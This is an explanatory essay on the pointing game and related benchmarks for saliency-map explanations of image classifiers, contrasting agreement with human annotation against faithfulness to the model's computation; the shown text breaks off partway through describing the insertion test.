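# The Pointing Game and Its Critics: Should Explanations of AI Models Match Human Judgement or the Model's Own Computation?

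## What the pointing game measures

The pointing game tests explanations of image classifiers. An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores a picture for each category it has learned, such as "dog" or "car". Nobody can tell from the network's millions of parameters why a picture got a high score for "dog", so researchers have built tools to mark the parts of the picture that mattered to the score. The pointing game counts a hit when the point that a tool marks most strongly lies on the object that people outlined, and a miss when it lies anywhere else.

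*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, and researchers still report results on it. The standing objection is that a classifier may use evidence outside the object. A road, for example, may raise its confidence that a picture shows a car. An explanation that correctly points to the road then counts as a miss. The objection stems from a disagreement over what a benchmark for explanations should measure. Some researchers want explanations to agree with human judgement, and others want them to be accurate about the model. Still others build test cases in which they know the model's evidence in advance, or test whether an explanation helps a person do a task.

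### Confidence scores and saliency maps

For each category $c$, a classifier computes a raw class score $y_c$. Many classifiers then convert these scores into probabilities that add up to one, using the softmax formula $P_c = e^{y_c} / \sum_k e^{y_k}$. Researchers use either $y_c$ or $P_c$ as the confidence score. $P_c$ can rise even when $y_c$ doesn't, because it also depends on the scores of other categories and rises when they fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score for that reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Classifiers for photographs with several objects usually score each category separately, so one picture can get high confidence for both "bird" and "person".

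A model's confidence can have odd causes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran ResNet50, a widely used network, on a photograph of two birds and got confidence scores of 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". Their explanation tool traced most of the evidence for "person" to the bird on the left.

A tool of this kind is called an attribution method. Its output for a picture is a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to the model's output. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the picture. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define an attribution method as a function that takes a trained model and an input of $d$ numbers and returns $d$ importance scores. They also point out that infinitely many maps fit, because there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to account for.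 Each method chooses a map by its own rule, and different methods can produce different maps for the same picture and classifier, so a test is needed.

Simonyan and colleagues proposed the gradient map, which uses the derivative of the class score $y_c$ with respect to each pixel value. The importance of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of an image $I$ is the largest magnitude of this derivative over the three colour channels, $\max_k |\partial y_c / \partial I_{ijk}|$. A high value means that the class score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel.

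Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last layer of the network that still has a spatial layout. That layer consists of many small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each showing where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. It then adds the grids and sets negative totals to zero, which gives $\max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, and stretches the result over the picture. The grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in two common networks of the time.

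Masking methods don't need access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, applies many random masks $m$ to the image $I$ and averages the masks, weighting each by the classifier's confidence $f$ on the masked image. The importance of a pixel $p$ is then the average confidence over the masks that leave it visible, $\mathbb{E}[f(I \odot m) \mid m(p) = 1]$.

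Saliency maps were meant partly for finding objects from early on. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to coincide with the object, and they used their maps to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw boxes around objects. Their network, trained only on labels for whole images, had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

### The 2016 protocol

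Zhang and colleagues wanted to locate objects in crowded scenes using a classifier that nobody had trained to locate anything. Their method, Excitation Backprop, starts at the output unit for a category and passes probability down through the network, layer by layer, along the connections that excited that unit. They used the pointing game to test how well the method located objects.

1. Take a picture in which annotators marked a category, say "dog", and ask the attribution method for its map for "dog". The cue comes from the annotation, so it makes no difference whether the classifier itself would have answered "dog".
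2. Find the single highest point of the map.
3. Count a hit if that point lies on any annotated dog in the picture or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise count a miss.
4. Compute the accuracy for each category, and average over the categories:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits} + \#\text{Misses}}$$

Because of the last step, a rare category counts as much as a common one. The 15-pixel margin allows for the imprecision of coarse methods. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side for images 224 pixels across. Each cell covered about 32 pixels, so the peak could easily land just outside a small object.

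The team ran the test on the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, which have boxes around the objects, and on 40,137 photographs from COCO, which have outlines of objects from 80 categories. Because the game is trivial when one large object fills the frame, the team also reported results on a "difficult" subset for each category. In these images, objects of the cued category cover less than a quarter of the picture in total, and at least one other category is present as a distractor.

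The pointing game does not require a map to cover the object, and it does not count how well the model classifies. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that it compares only the "spatial selectiveness" of the maps. Earlier work aimed to visualise or explain a classifier's decision, whereas they wanted discriminative maps for localisation. The scoring rule is right for that goal, because someone who wants to find the dog has no use for a point on the leash, however much the leash contributed to the classifier's score.

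These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, for GoogleNet, the network on which most methods did best. Besides gradient maps and CAM, the comparison included deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation, which also pass a score back through the network.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
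| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient map | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop subtracts a map for "not a dog" from the map for "dog", which cancels whatever the two have in common. On the difficult subsets, it scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the next best method. The plain version did about as well as the much older gradient map.

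### What the centre baseline shows

The first row of the table is a baseline that always points at the center of the image. It scores 69.5% on VOC without using the image's content or the classifier. People tend to center the subject when they take photographs, so the center point often lands on it, especially when the subject is large.

Placing a fixed dot at the centre of every image is therefore enough to get much of a respectable-looking score on VOC. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 72.8% with GoogleNet, only 3.3 points above the dot. With an older network, CNN-S, it scored 68.1%, and it was below the dot on both the full set and the difficult images. The difficult images separate methods from the baseline better. The gradient map's lead over the dot grows from 9.8 points to 18.8, and the contrastive method's from 15.6 to 29.7, though the dot still scores 42.6% there.

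The baseline's dot in the middle of the image carries no information about the classifier but still scores hits, so a hit is at best weak evidence that a map describes the classifier. Beating the baseline shows that a map responds to what is in the picture, but not that it responds to what the classifier did with the picture. An object detector unconnected to the classifier would also beat the baseline easily.

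The problem persists with newer data. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a video classifier on 300 annotated clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. The baseline, the centre point of the frame, fell inside an annotated box in 70% of frames. Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, also scored 70%, and Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 66%. Two methods designed for this type of network beat the baseline, scoring 81% and 90%. The team attributed the baseline's high score to annotated objects tending to appear near the centre of the frame, and took it as a reason to report faithfulness tests alongside localisation.

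### Variants that use more of the map

The pointing game scores a map only by where its peak falls, so the rest of the map doesn't affect the result. *The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) gives examples. One map for "zebra" has 61.6% of its total importance on the zebra, and one for "person" has 14.7% on the person. Both count as full hits because their peaks lie on target. A map for "horse" has 64.6% of its importance on the horse but counts as a miss because its peak falls just outside the outline.

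Ties are another weakness. *Q-GroundCAM* (Rajabi and Košecká, 2024) applied the game to models that match pictures with phrases. For one of them, BLIP-large, 965 of 14,481 test cases had several equally high peaks, some inside the annotated box and some outside it. The result in these cases depends on which peak the software happens to pick.

The usual repair is to ask what share of the whole map falls on the object. Let $S_p \ge 0$ be the importance of pixel $p$ and let $G$ be the set of pixels in the annotated region. Then

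$$\text{share of mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} S_p}{\sum_{\text{all } p} S_p}.$$

This ratio goes by several names, and its versions differ mainly in what $G$ represents. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed the energy-based pointing game, in which $G$ is a bounding box. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses relevance mass accuracy, in which $G$ is an exact mask of the relevant object or objects. Raatikainen and Rahtu use the outline of the object, slightly widened because its outer edge may also matter to the classifier. Every version gives partial credit, so a near miss no longer counts as a total failure. Importance scattered over the background lowers the score, and ties no longer matter.

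Scoring methods by share of mass instead of by peak can change their ranking. On ResNet50, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that Guided Backpropagation, a sharpened gradient map, ranked last of six methods on the pointing game but third on share of mass. Trędowicz and colleagues found that the top two methods swapped places. MambaLRP, a form of relevance propagation, had its peak inside the box in 90% of frames, against 81% for READ, but READ had 86% of its positive importance inside the box, against 81% for MambaLRP.

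Large objects inflate the share of mass, just as central ones inflate the hit rate, because a map that gives every pixel the same value scores the fraction of the picture that $G$ covers. Wang and colleagues dropped every image in which the object filled more than half the frame. On 500 of the remaining ImageNet images, their own method reached 63.7%, Grad-CAM 48.1% and RISE 36.3%.

Arras and colleagues add a companion measure, relevance rank accuracy. For an object that covers K pixels, it is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object. Only the order of the pixels counts, so a few extreme values cannot dominate the result as they can in a sum.

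Intersection over union repairs a different omission, the fact that the pointing game never asks whether a map covers the object. The experimenter picks a threshold, keeps the set $A$ of pixels above it, and computes

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A \cup G|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 when the highlighted region and the object coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. It falls when the map extends beyond the object or misses part of it. The measure is older than the pointing game, and Zhang and colleagues also used it in a separate ImageNet experiment, where a box drawn from the map had to reach an IoU of 0.5. The contrastive method that won the pointing game failed on 57.0% of images in this experiment, while the plain version failed on 38.7%, because the contrastive map tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. Arras and colleagues consider this a defect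 of IoU, since a classifier may well use only part of an object, and a map that shows this should not be penalized. The result also depends on the threshold used to select the highlighted region, which Zhang and colleagues tuned separately for each method.

Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the game. They objected that it measures only precision, meaning whether a map for a category known to be present points to the right place. To measure recall as well, they instead computed maps for the classifier's top five predictions.

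All these formulas compare the map $S$ with the annotated region $G$, and the classifier affects the score only through $S$. Arras and colleagues could generate $G$ with a rendering program because they used artificial scenes whose background carries no information. On photographs, human annotators draw $G$, so even a better formula for the overlap would still compare the map with their annotations.

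### Plausibility and faithfulness

The vocabulary for this difference comes mostly from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with a second component that has learned from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. Its justifications may persuade people, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made the decision. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model arrived at it.

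Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of the explanation nor "gold labels", the correct answers that people supply, because both reflect people's ideas of what the model *should* do. They did not discuss the pointing game, but it uses gold labels for both the cue and the region. Petsiuk and colleagues list the game as "a human evaluation metric". Their own two tests instead delete or insert pixels and track the classifier's confidence.

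The pointing game's dependence on labels excludes some useful maps. In one example, ResNet50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. The map suggests which animal the network got wrong and perhaps why, but the pointing game cannot score it because the photograph contains no annotated cow.

The pointing game does not quite measure plausibility either, since nobody asks people whether they find the maps convincing. It uses the object as a stand-in for the *human-salient features*, the parts of the input that people regard as the evidence for the label. But the VOC and COCO annotators marked where the objects are, not what they used to identify them, and people, too, may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. Faithfulness concerns the *model-relevant features*, the parts of the input on which the model's output depends.

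When the classifier relies on the object itself, a hit means the map agrees with both human judgement and the classifier's computation. A miss can mean that the map is wrong about the classifier, or that the map is right and the classifier used something other than the object. The score is the same in both cases. One of the failures that Zhang and colleagues show could have either cause. A map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and they explain that faucets and sinks often occur together. If the network had learned from this to raise its score for "sink" when a faucet is present, the map was accurate. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" concentrates on the child, and they instead treat this as a finding about the classifier, which seems to depend on a child being present to recognize a father.

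## The case for scoring explanations against human annotation

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose automatic ways to score explanations. The most common approach, found in 119 of them, compares an explanation with a reference answer that comes with the dataset. In 69 of those 119, people supplied the reference, either by marking the evidence for a label or by drawing boxes and outlines for some other purpose.

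The arguments for scoring explanations against human annotation rest on different assumptions. Some of these arguments hold even if a classifier relies partly on the road beside the car.

### Accuracy as a sign of the right evidence

Suppose a classifier recognises dogs in kitchens, on beaches and in snow. It has probably learned what dogs look like, since little else in those pictures consistently appears with the label. If a saliency map for "dog" then peaks on a sofa, it is more likely that the map is wrong than that the classifier relies on sofas. On this view, the dog's outline is a good guess at where the model finds its evidence, so the pointing game does test whether a map accurately describes the model.

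Dembinsky and colleagues write that such comparisons assume accurate predictions imply "alignment with the intended rationale". Some researchers therefore score only the images that the model classifies correctly and with enough confidence, though the 2016 protocol has no such filter. Dembinsky and colleagues don't accept the assumption as a general rule. They see no reason why a model's evidence should match people's evidence, and they class comparisons with human annotation as tests of plausibility.

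In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built small datasets in which the assumption fails. One has two classes of 5-by-5-pixel images. In the first class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row are all different colours. In the second class, neither is true. A network can classify the images perfectly using either the corners or the top row, and theirs learned the corner rule every time. An annotator who expected it to use the top row would have marked every accurate map as a miss.

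Their second example, Decoy MNIST, adds a small grey patch to a corner of each handwritten digit picture. In the training pictures, each digit has its own shade of patch. A network reached 99.6% accuracy on those pictures, but only 55% on test pictures with random shades. If the shades had also matched the digits in the test pictures, the accuracy figure would not have shown that the network was relying on the patch. High accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned to recognise an object only if the test pictures break the link between the object and its usual surroundings.

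### Crowded scenes and a common yardstick

Scoring explanations on pictures with several objects requires a weaker assumption. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, a method that returns the same map for both can score at most one hit, unless the animals overlap. This test is fair as long as the evidence for "dog" lies nearer the dog than the cat, which is plausible even for a classifier that also uses the leash. Zhang and colleagues designed their contrastive maps to separate classes in this way.

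Captions make the test harder. In *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations*, Yang, Kafle and colleagues (2022) work with vision-language models, which score how well a picture and a text match. One of their pictures shows a boy in traditional Asian clothing looking back at a woman in a skirt. For the phrase about the traditional clothing, an older system picked out the woman's clothes. A pointing test with a box around the boy's clothes catches that mistake.

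Annotations are also easy to reuse. VOC and COCO already had boxes and outlines when Zhang's team needed them, and later teams can use the same ones. Dembinsky and colleagues contrast automatic scores with the habit of printing a few attractive heatmaps, which invites cherry-picking and gives no basis for comparing papers. Researchers can also use a fixed set of boxes to compare systems that have little in common. Yang's team, for example, used the same photographs to score heatmaps by their peak and object detectors by the centre of their best box.

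The saving disappears where annotation requires expertise, as in medicine. A shared measure also doesn't establish what counts as a good result. Dembinsky's team found that few of the measures they reviewed have a clear threshold.

### Uses that need a location

Some people use saliency maps to locate objects and don't need to know which parts of the image the classifier used. For example, engineers can train a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, without paying anyone to outline objects. They train a classifier on image labels, compute its saliency maps, and use the highlighted regions as rough first outlines.

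Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, point out that a map can be faithful to the classifier and still be a poor outline. A classifier may recognise a bird by its belly alone, but an outline has to include the whole bird. They therefore want explanations "judged relative to use". On the VOC 2012 photographs, they measured the overlap (IoU) between thresholded maps and the true outlines. Grad-CAM reached 0.70 and Integrated Gradients 0.55. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the picture, reached 0.46. Someone who needs outlines can use this ranking without knowing what evidence the classifier used.

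They also combined maps from several methods and used them to prompt SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. The resulting outlines scored 78.4%, compared with 79.4% for a network trained on full human outlines. They credit SAM2 with correcting the maps, so the score reflects SAM2's performance more than the quality of the maps.

Matching phrases to image regions is another such use. Given the phrase "the guitar", the system has to locate the guitar, so a map that also covers the player's hands is inaccurate, even if the hands helped the system find it.

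### Maps that people can recognise

Dembinsky and colleagues describe explanation as a two-stage process in which a method produces information about the model and a person then interprets it. Faithfulness concerns only the first stage. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) object that a heatmap alone leaves analysts to interpret it by eye and according to their prior beliefs. They compare each map with annotated features, so that an analyst can sort thousands of cases by whether the highlighted region covers the object, part of it, or something else.

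This is a good argument for maps that highlight recognisable things, but a weaker one for the pointing game. Train tracks are as easy to recognise as a locomotive, and an analyst learns a good deal from a map that highlights them, but the pointing game counts that map as a miss. Whether recognisable maps help people with a task is a separate question that requires experiments with people.

### Seven methods against radiologists

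Several of these arguments apply to chest X-rays. Doctors need to know where an abnormality is, companies already sell software that displays saliency maps, and radiologists can say where a map should highlight. A team at Stanford University compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes.

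The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM; Integrated Gradients; layer-wise relevance propagation and the similar DeepLIFT; and occlusion, which covers patches of the image. They trained classifiers on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 X-rays, and tested the maps on 668 X-rays from 500 other patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so the team could compare the methods' scores with a human score.

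All seven methods did worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet121 was generally the best combination. These are its results against the human benchmark:

| | Overlap (mean IoU) | Hit rate (pointing game) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the radiologists | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |
| Findings on which it was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
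| Findings on which it was significantly better | 2 of 10 | none |

The human benchmark matters because radiologists don't fully agree with each other. Their mean overlap with the reference outlines peaked at 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so nobody should expect a method to approach 1. They agreed more on where to point, with hit rates above 0.9 for four of the findings. The team recommends reporting both overlap and hit rate.

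The study gives mixed support to the argument from accuracy. Across the ten findings, the maps overlapped the outlines better when the classifier was more confident, although the correlation was modest (0.285, where 1 is perfect). The results for support devices are evidence against the argument. These were among the findings the classifier detected best, with an AUROC of 0.969, meaning it ranked an X-ray with a device above one without in about 97% of pairs. Yet the map's peak landed on the device only 35.5% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists.

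The classifier may have relied on something other than the devices themselves to detect them, or the maps may have been too coarse to show them. The team found that localisation was worse for small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings, and they suspect Grad-CAM's coarse grid is the cause. On an image about 2,000 pixels across, each grid cell is more than 140 pixels wide, far wider than many tubes.

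They acknowledged that they could not tell whether the map, the classifier or both were at fault. Saliency maps are meant to expose flawed classifiers. The team's "nightmare scenario" is an inaccurate map of a sound classifier, because doctors might then reject the classifier.

### Training models to use the intended evidence

Another response to a mismatch is to change the model. Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. They cite a hospital model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data had done well because they received better care, so using the model to decide who gets care would have endangered them.

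Their method adds a penalty to the training objective. An annotator supplies a mask $A$, where $A_{nd} = 1$ means that input feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. With $y_{nk}$ as the correct label and $\hat y_{nk}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2,$$

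plus a standard penalty on large weights. The left-hand sum rewards right answers. The right-hand sum grows when the output is sensitive to features that the annotator ruled out, and $\lambda_1$ sets how much that counts. The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because even a sound model can have small gradients when it is far from changing its answer.

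On Decoy MNIST, masking the grey patches raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits. This result is convincing because it doesn't depend on an explanation map, since the network became more accurate in conditions where the patches were useless. Ross's team say that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour, provided the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully.

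Later work trains models using boxes around the object. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compares several training penalties. Penalizing the share of a map's mass outside the box gave the best scores on the energy-based pointing game, which scores maps on that same share. Another penalty, which pushed maps to fill the whole box, generally gave the best IoU. Each penalty therefore did best on the score it most resembled. The share-of-mass penalty also concentrated the map on the object within the box, even though the boxes did not outline the object.

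Yang and colleagues apply the idea to a vision-language model called ALBEF, using Grad-CAM maps and a method they call attention mask consistency. Let $A_{ij}$ now be the map's value at a location. Their main penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; \max_{\text{outside}} A_{ij} - \max_{\text{inside}} A_{ij} + \Delta\big),$$

which falls to zero once the highest point inside the human box exceeds the highest point outside it by a margin $\Delta$. This is close to the pointing game rewritten as a training objective. After training on boxes from one collection, Visual Genome, the model's accuracy on another, Flickr30k, rose from 79.14% to 86.59%. The penalty above, without the additional term they used, already gave 86.56%.

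This is a real improvement at finding things in pictures, and it carried over to photographs outside the training set. It is harder to interpret as evidence about explanations. For "the guitar", the original model's map covered several other regions, which the team writes "probably contribute to the detection of guitar" but don't match what a person would annotate. After training, the map covered the guitar. The model may have stopped using the other regions, or Grad-CAM may have stopped showing them, and pointing tests can't show which happened.

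### Testing the model instead of the explainer

Yang's team raised the score by more than seven points without changing the explanation method. A localisation score depends on both the model and the explainer, and researchers can hold either one fixed. If they compare explainers on one model, they need the annotation to show where that model's evidence lies, which nobody has checked. Comparing models with one explainer only requires the annotation to show where the evidence *ought* to lie, which people are entitled to decide.

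Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used the pointing game in this second way in *Women also Snowboard*. They found that a model captioning photographs could choose "man" or "woman" from the surroundings, such as a snowboard or a kitchen. In one photograph, a standard model's map for the gender word did not highlight the person. Burns's team calls this unacceptable even though the model got the gender right. They don't object to using context in general, and note that a nearby computer can help a model recognise a mouse.

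Their own model, Equalizer, is trained to give "man" and "woman" equal probability when the person in a photograph is blanked out, and to be confident when the person is visible. The team then checked whether the peak of the map for the gender word fell on the person, and it did so more often for Equalizer. Two choices make this a better test than most. The team did not train on the maps, so Equalizer could not raise its score just by learning to produce maps that looked better. They also used two kinds of map, Grad-CAM and occlusion, so the result did not depend on the quirks of one method.

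The standard model's behaviour provided evidence too. Men outnumbered women about three to one in the original test set. When the team balanced the numbers, the model's error rate on gender rose from 12.8% to 19.3%, as one would expect if it relied on how often each word occurred in training.

Boggust and colleagues likewise treat a mismatch as a finding about the model. Besides IoU, they compute the share of the annotated region that the map covers and the share of the map that lies in the annotated region. They use these scores, along with whether the prediction was correct, to sort cases into eight patterns. A correct prediction with no overlap suggests that the model relied on context, as with an electric locomotive recognised by the tracks around it. A wrong prediction with no overlap may mean that context misled the model, as when it used snow to predict "arctic fox".

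This use still requires a map that is roughly accurate about the model. Boggust's team treats the accuracy of saliency methods as a separate research question, but an analyst who concludes that the model relied on the tracks needs the map to be accurate. The Stanford team advised against using saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a medical classifier relies on. A localisation score is most persuasive as a test of a model when a change in the model's behaviour supports it, as in Decoy MNIST and the balanced captions.

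### The cat and the litter box

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, keep expert annotation but give it a limited role. Their example is a picture of a cat beside a litter box, which a model labels "cat". They want an explanation to meet four criteria:

- **Meaningful:** it picks out the relevant signal, here the cat, as an expert would mark it.
- **Aligned:** it is what the model builds its prediction from, and not an account constructed afterwards.
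- **Robust:** it stays the same when the litter box is removed.
- **Sufficient:** the model reaches the same prediction from the highlighted parts alone.

Only the first criterion uses annotation. A map can meet it by highlighting the cat even when the model relied on the litter box, and anyone checking the map by eye would then miss the problem. Lobet and Chiaromonte count all four criteria as parts of "faithfulness", using the word more broadly than Jacovi and Goldberg, who exclude agreement with people from it.

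To secure alignment, they design networks that compute a coefficient for every pixel, multiply each pixel by its coefficient, and add up the results to get the prediction. The coefficients form a map that serves as the explanation. In a test on detecting triangles among simple drawn shapes, one version of the network classified accurately, but its maps found the triangles hardly better than chance. This result is the best support for keeping a criterion based on annotation, because the maps accurately recorded the final sum but were useless to a reader. Other versions, with a part designed to preserve spatial layout, produced maps that did find the triangles. Showing the network just 25 correct maps during training, 3% of the examples, substantially improved its maps without harming its accuracy.

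Even an aligned map can omit something the prediction depended on. The network computes its coefficients from the whole picture, so the litter box can raise the coefficients on the cat's pixels. The map then shows only the cat, even though it adds up exactly to the prediction. Comparing the map with an expert's outline of the cat would not reveal the litter box's influence, but removing the litter box and recomputing the map could.

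## The case for faithfulness to the model

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps by changing parts of the picture and recording how the classifier's confidence changes. They wanted to know whether a map shows the "true cause" of a decision, and they argued that human annotation can't reveal that cause.

### The road and the car

Their typical case is a photograph of a car driving on a road. Suppose the classifier has learned that roads and cars go together, so the road raises its confidence in "car". An accurate map then highlights the road. A test that uses a box around the car penalises the map for this, whether the test scores only the location of the peak or the share of mass inside the box. They also mention that a classifier might use grass to detect cows.

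The objection holds even if the classifier is wrong to use the road. A classifier that depends on roads may fail on a car in a showroom. An engineer who wants to find that weakness needs a map that highlights the road, but a localisation score favours maps that leave it out.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the more general point that tests of this kind compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. The box around the car is the same for every classifier, although the correct map may differ between them. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, add that people can annotate where a target is but not what evidence a model relies on, because that evidence is internal to the model. They still report localisation scores as a proxy, alongside tests of faithfulness.

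Samek, Binder and colleagues raised this concern before the pointing game was introduced, using the example of a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). A map that highlights the whole digit would match an outline of it perfectly, but they consider it useless as an explanation because it doesn't show what separates a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Their preferred map highlights the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left. The missing stroke is blank paper, which an outline of the digit would exclude, so evidence can lie outside the object even when the picture shows nothing else.

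### The faucet and the sink

The two failures that Zhang and colleagues illustrated in 2016 may not be failures if maps are judged by their faithfulness to the model. The map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and a map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They write that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet", but they would have had to cover the faucet and run the network again to know that the map was wrong.

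Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, found the same two cases but interpreted them the opposite way. They adapted RISE to object detectors, which output a box and a label for each object they find. Their maps highlighted the tap for "sink" and the poles for "skis", and they took this as a sign that detectors use context outside the box.

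They also averaged the maps over all the sinks that the detector found in COCO, and the average was high in the area above the sink. They realised only then that the annotators had not labelled the faucet as part of the sink, and that the detector had learned to use it because it appears there in most pictures. The average is better evidence than a single heatmap because random errors would not keep landing in the same place. The method hides parts of the picture, so a high value above the sink reflects how the detector's output responded when that area was visible or hidden.

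*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports pointing scores for its own method but warns that they measure only localisation, because detectors may use regions outside the object's bounding box.

### Why people can't supply the right answer

Jacovi and Goldberg give another reason to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they can't write the correct explanations for a test to use as a reference. Relying on gold labels is also a problem, because people need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as its right ones.

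The argument is strong against anyone who calls a heatmap wrong because it highlights a faucet, since that judgement relies on knowledge of sinks, not of the network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, likewise concludes that visual inspection can't tell a plausible explanation from a correct one.

The case for faithfulness is weaker as a reason to exclude all human knowledge when judging explanations. Researchers can learn what a model relies on by experimenting with it, or by training it to rely on a chosen feature, as when Petsiuk and Jain's team trained a detector on pictures with a coloured dot beside every fire hydrant. A reference answer obtained in either way is knowledge about the model, even though a person wrote it down.

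Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to pass a strict test of faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and on some inputs it must differ from what the model did. Researchers can therefore always find counterexamples, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep collecting them. They ask researchers instead to measure how faithful a method is, which would show whether it is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

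### Misses as findings

The pointing game penalises every map that points outside the box, even when the miss reveals something new. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) note in *Ablation Path Saliency* that these cases may be the most insightful, because they suggest that the classifier uses information from an unexpected place.

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the saliency maps for each VOC category by similarity and found that a classifier relied on a watermark in some of the pictures. A map that peaks on a watermark outside the object's box counts as a miss in the pointing game, even though it exposes a flaw in both the classifier and the dataset.

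Pointing scores can also affect how researchers build new methods. Most methods have settings, such as the amount of smoothing, and Sagemüller and Verdier observe that several research teams seem to have chosen theirs by pointing score. A team that does this will pick a setting that doesn't show the watermark over one that does.

### Deletion and insertion

A saliency map implies a ranking of pixels, which anyone who can run the classifier can test. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes an early version of this test, in which the experimenter removes the most relevant parts of the input first and measures the area between the original output and the output as it falls. Samek's team extended the idea to regions of colour photographs. The RISE paper's deletion and insertion tests are of the same kind.

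Deletion works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact picture and record its confidence $h_0$ in the category that the map explains.
2. Set the $N$ pixels that the map ranks highest to zero, run the classifier again, and record $h_1$.
3. Repeat with the next $N$ pixels until none are left, which takes $n$ steps.
4. Plot the confidence against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. With the trapezoid rule, this is

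$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}.$$

A low area is good. If the map has found the pixels that the classifier depends on, confidence falls early.

Insertion runs in the opposite direction:

1. Blur the picture heavily and record the classifier's confidence on the blurred copy.
2. Restore the $N$ pixels that the map ranks highest to their original values and record the confidence again.
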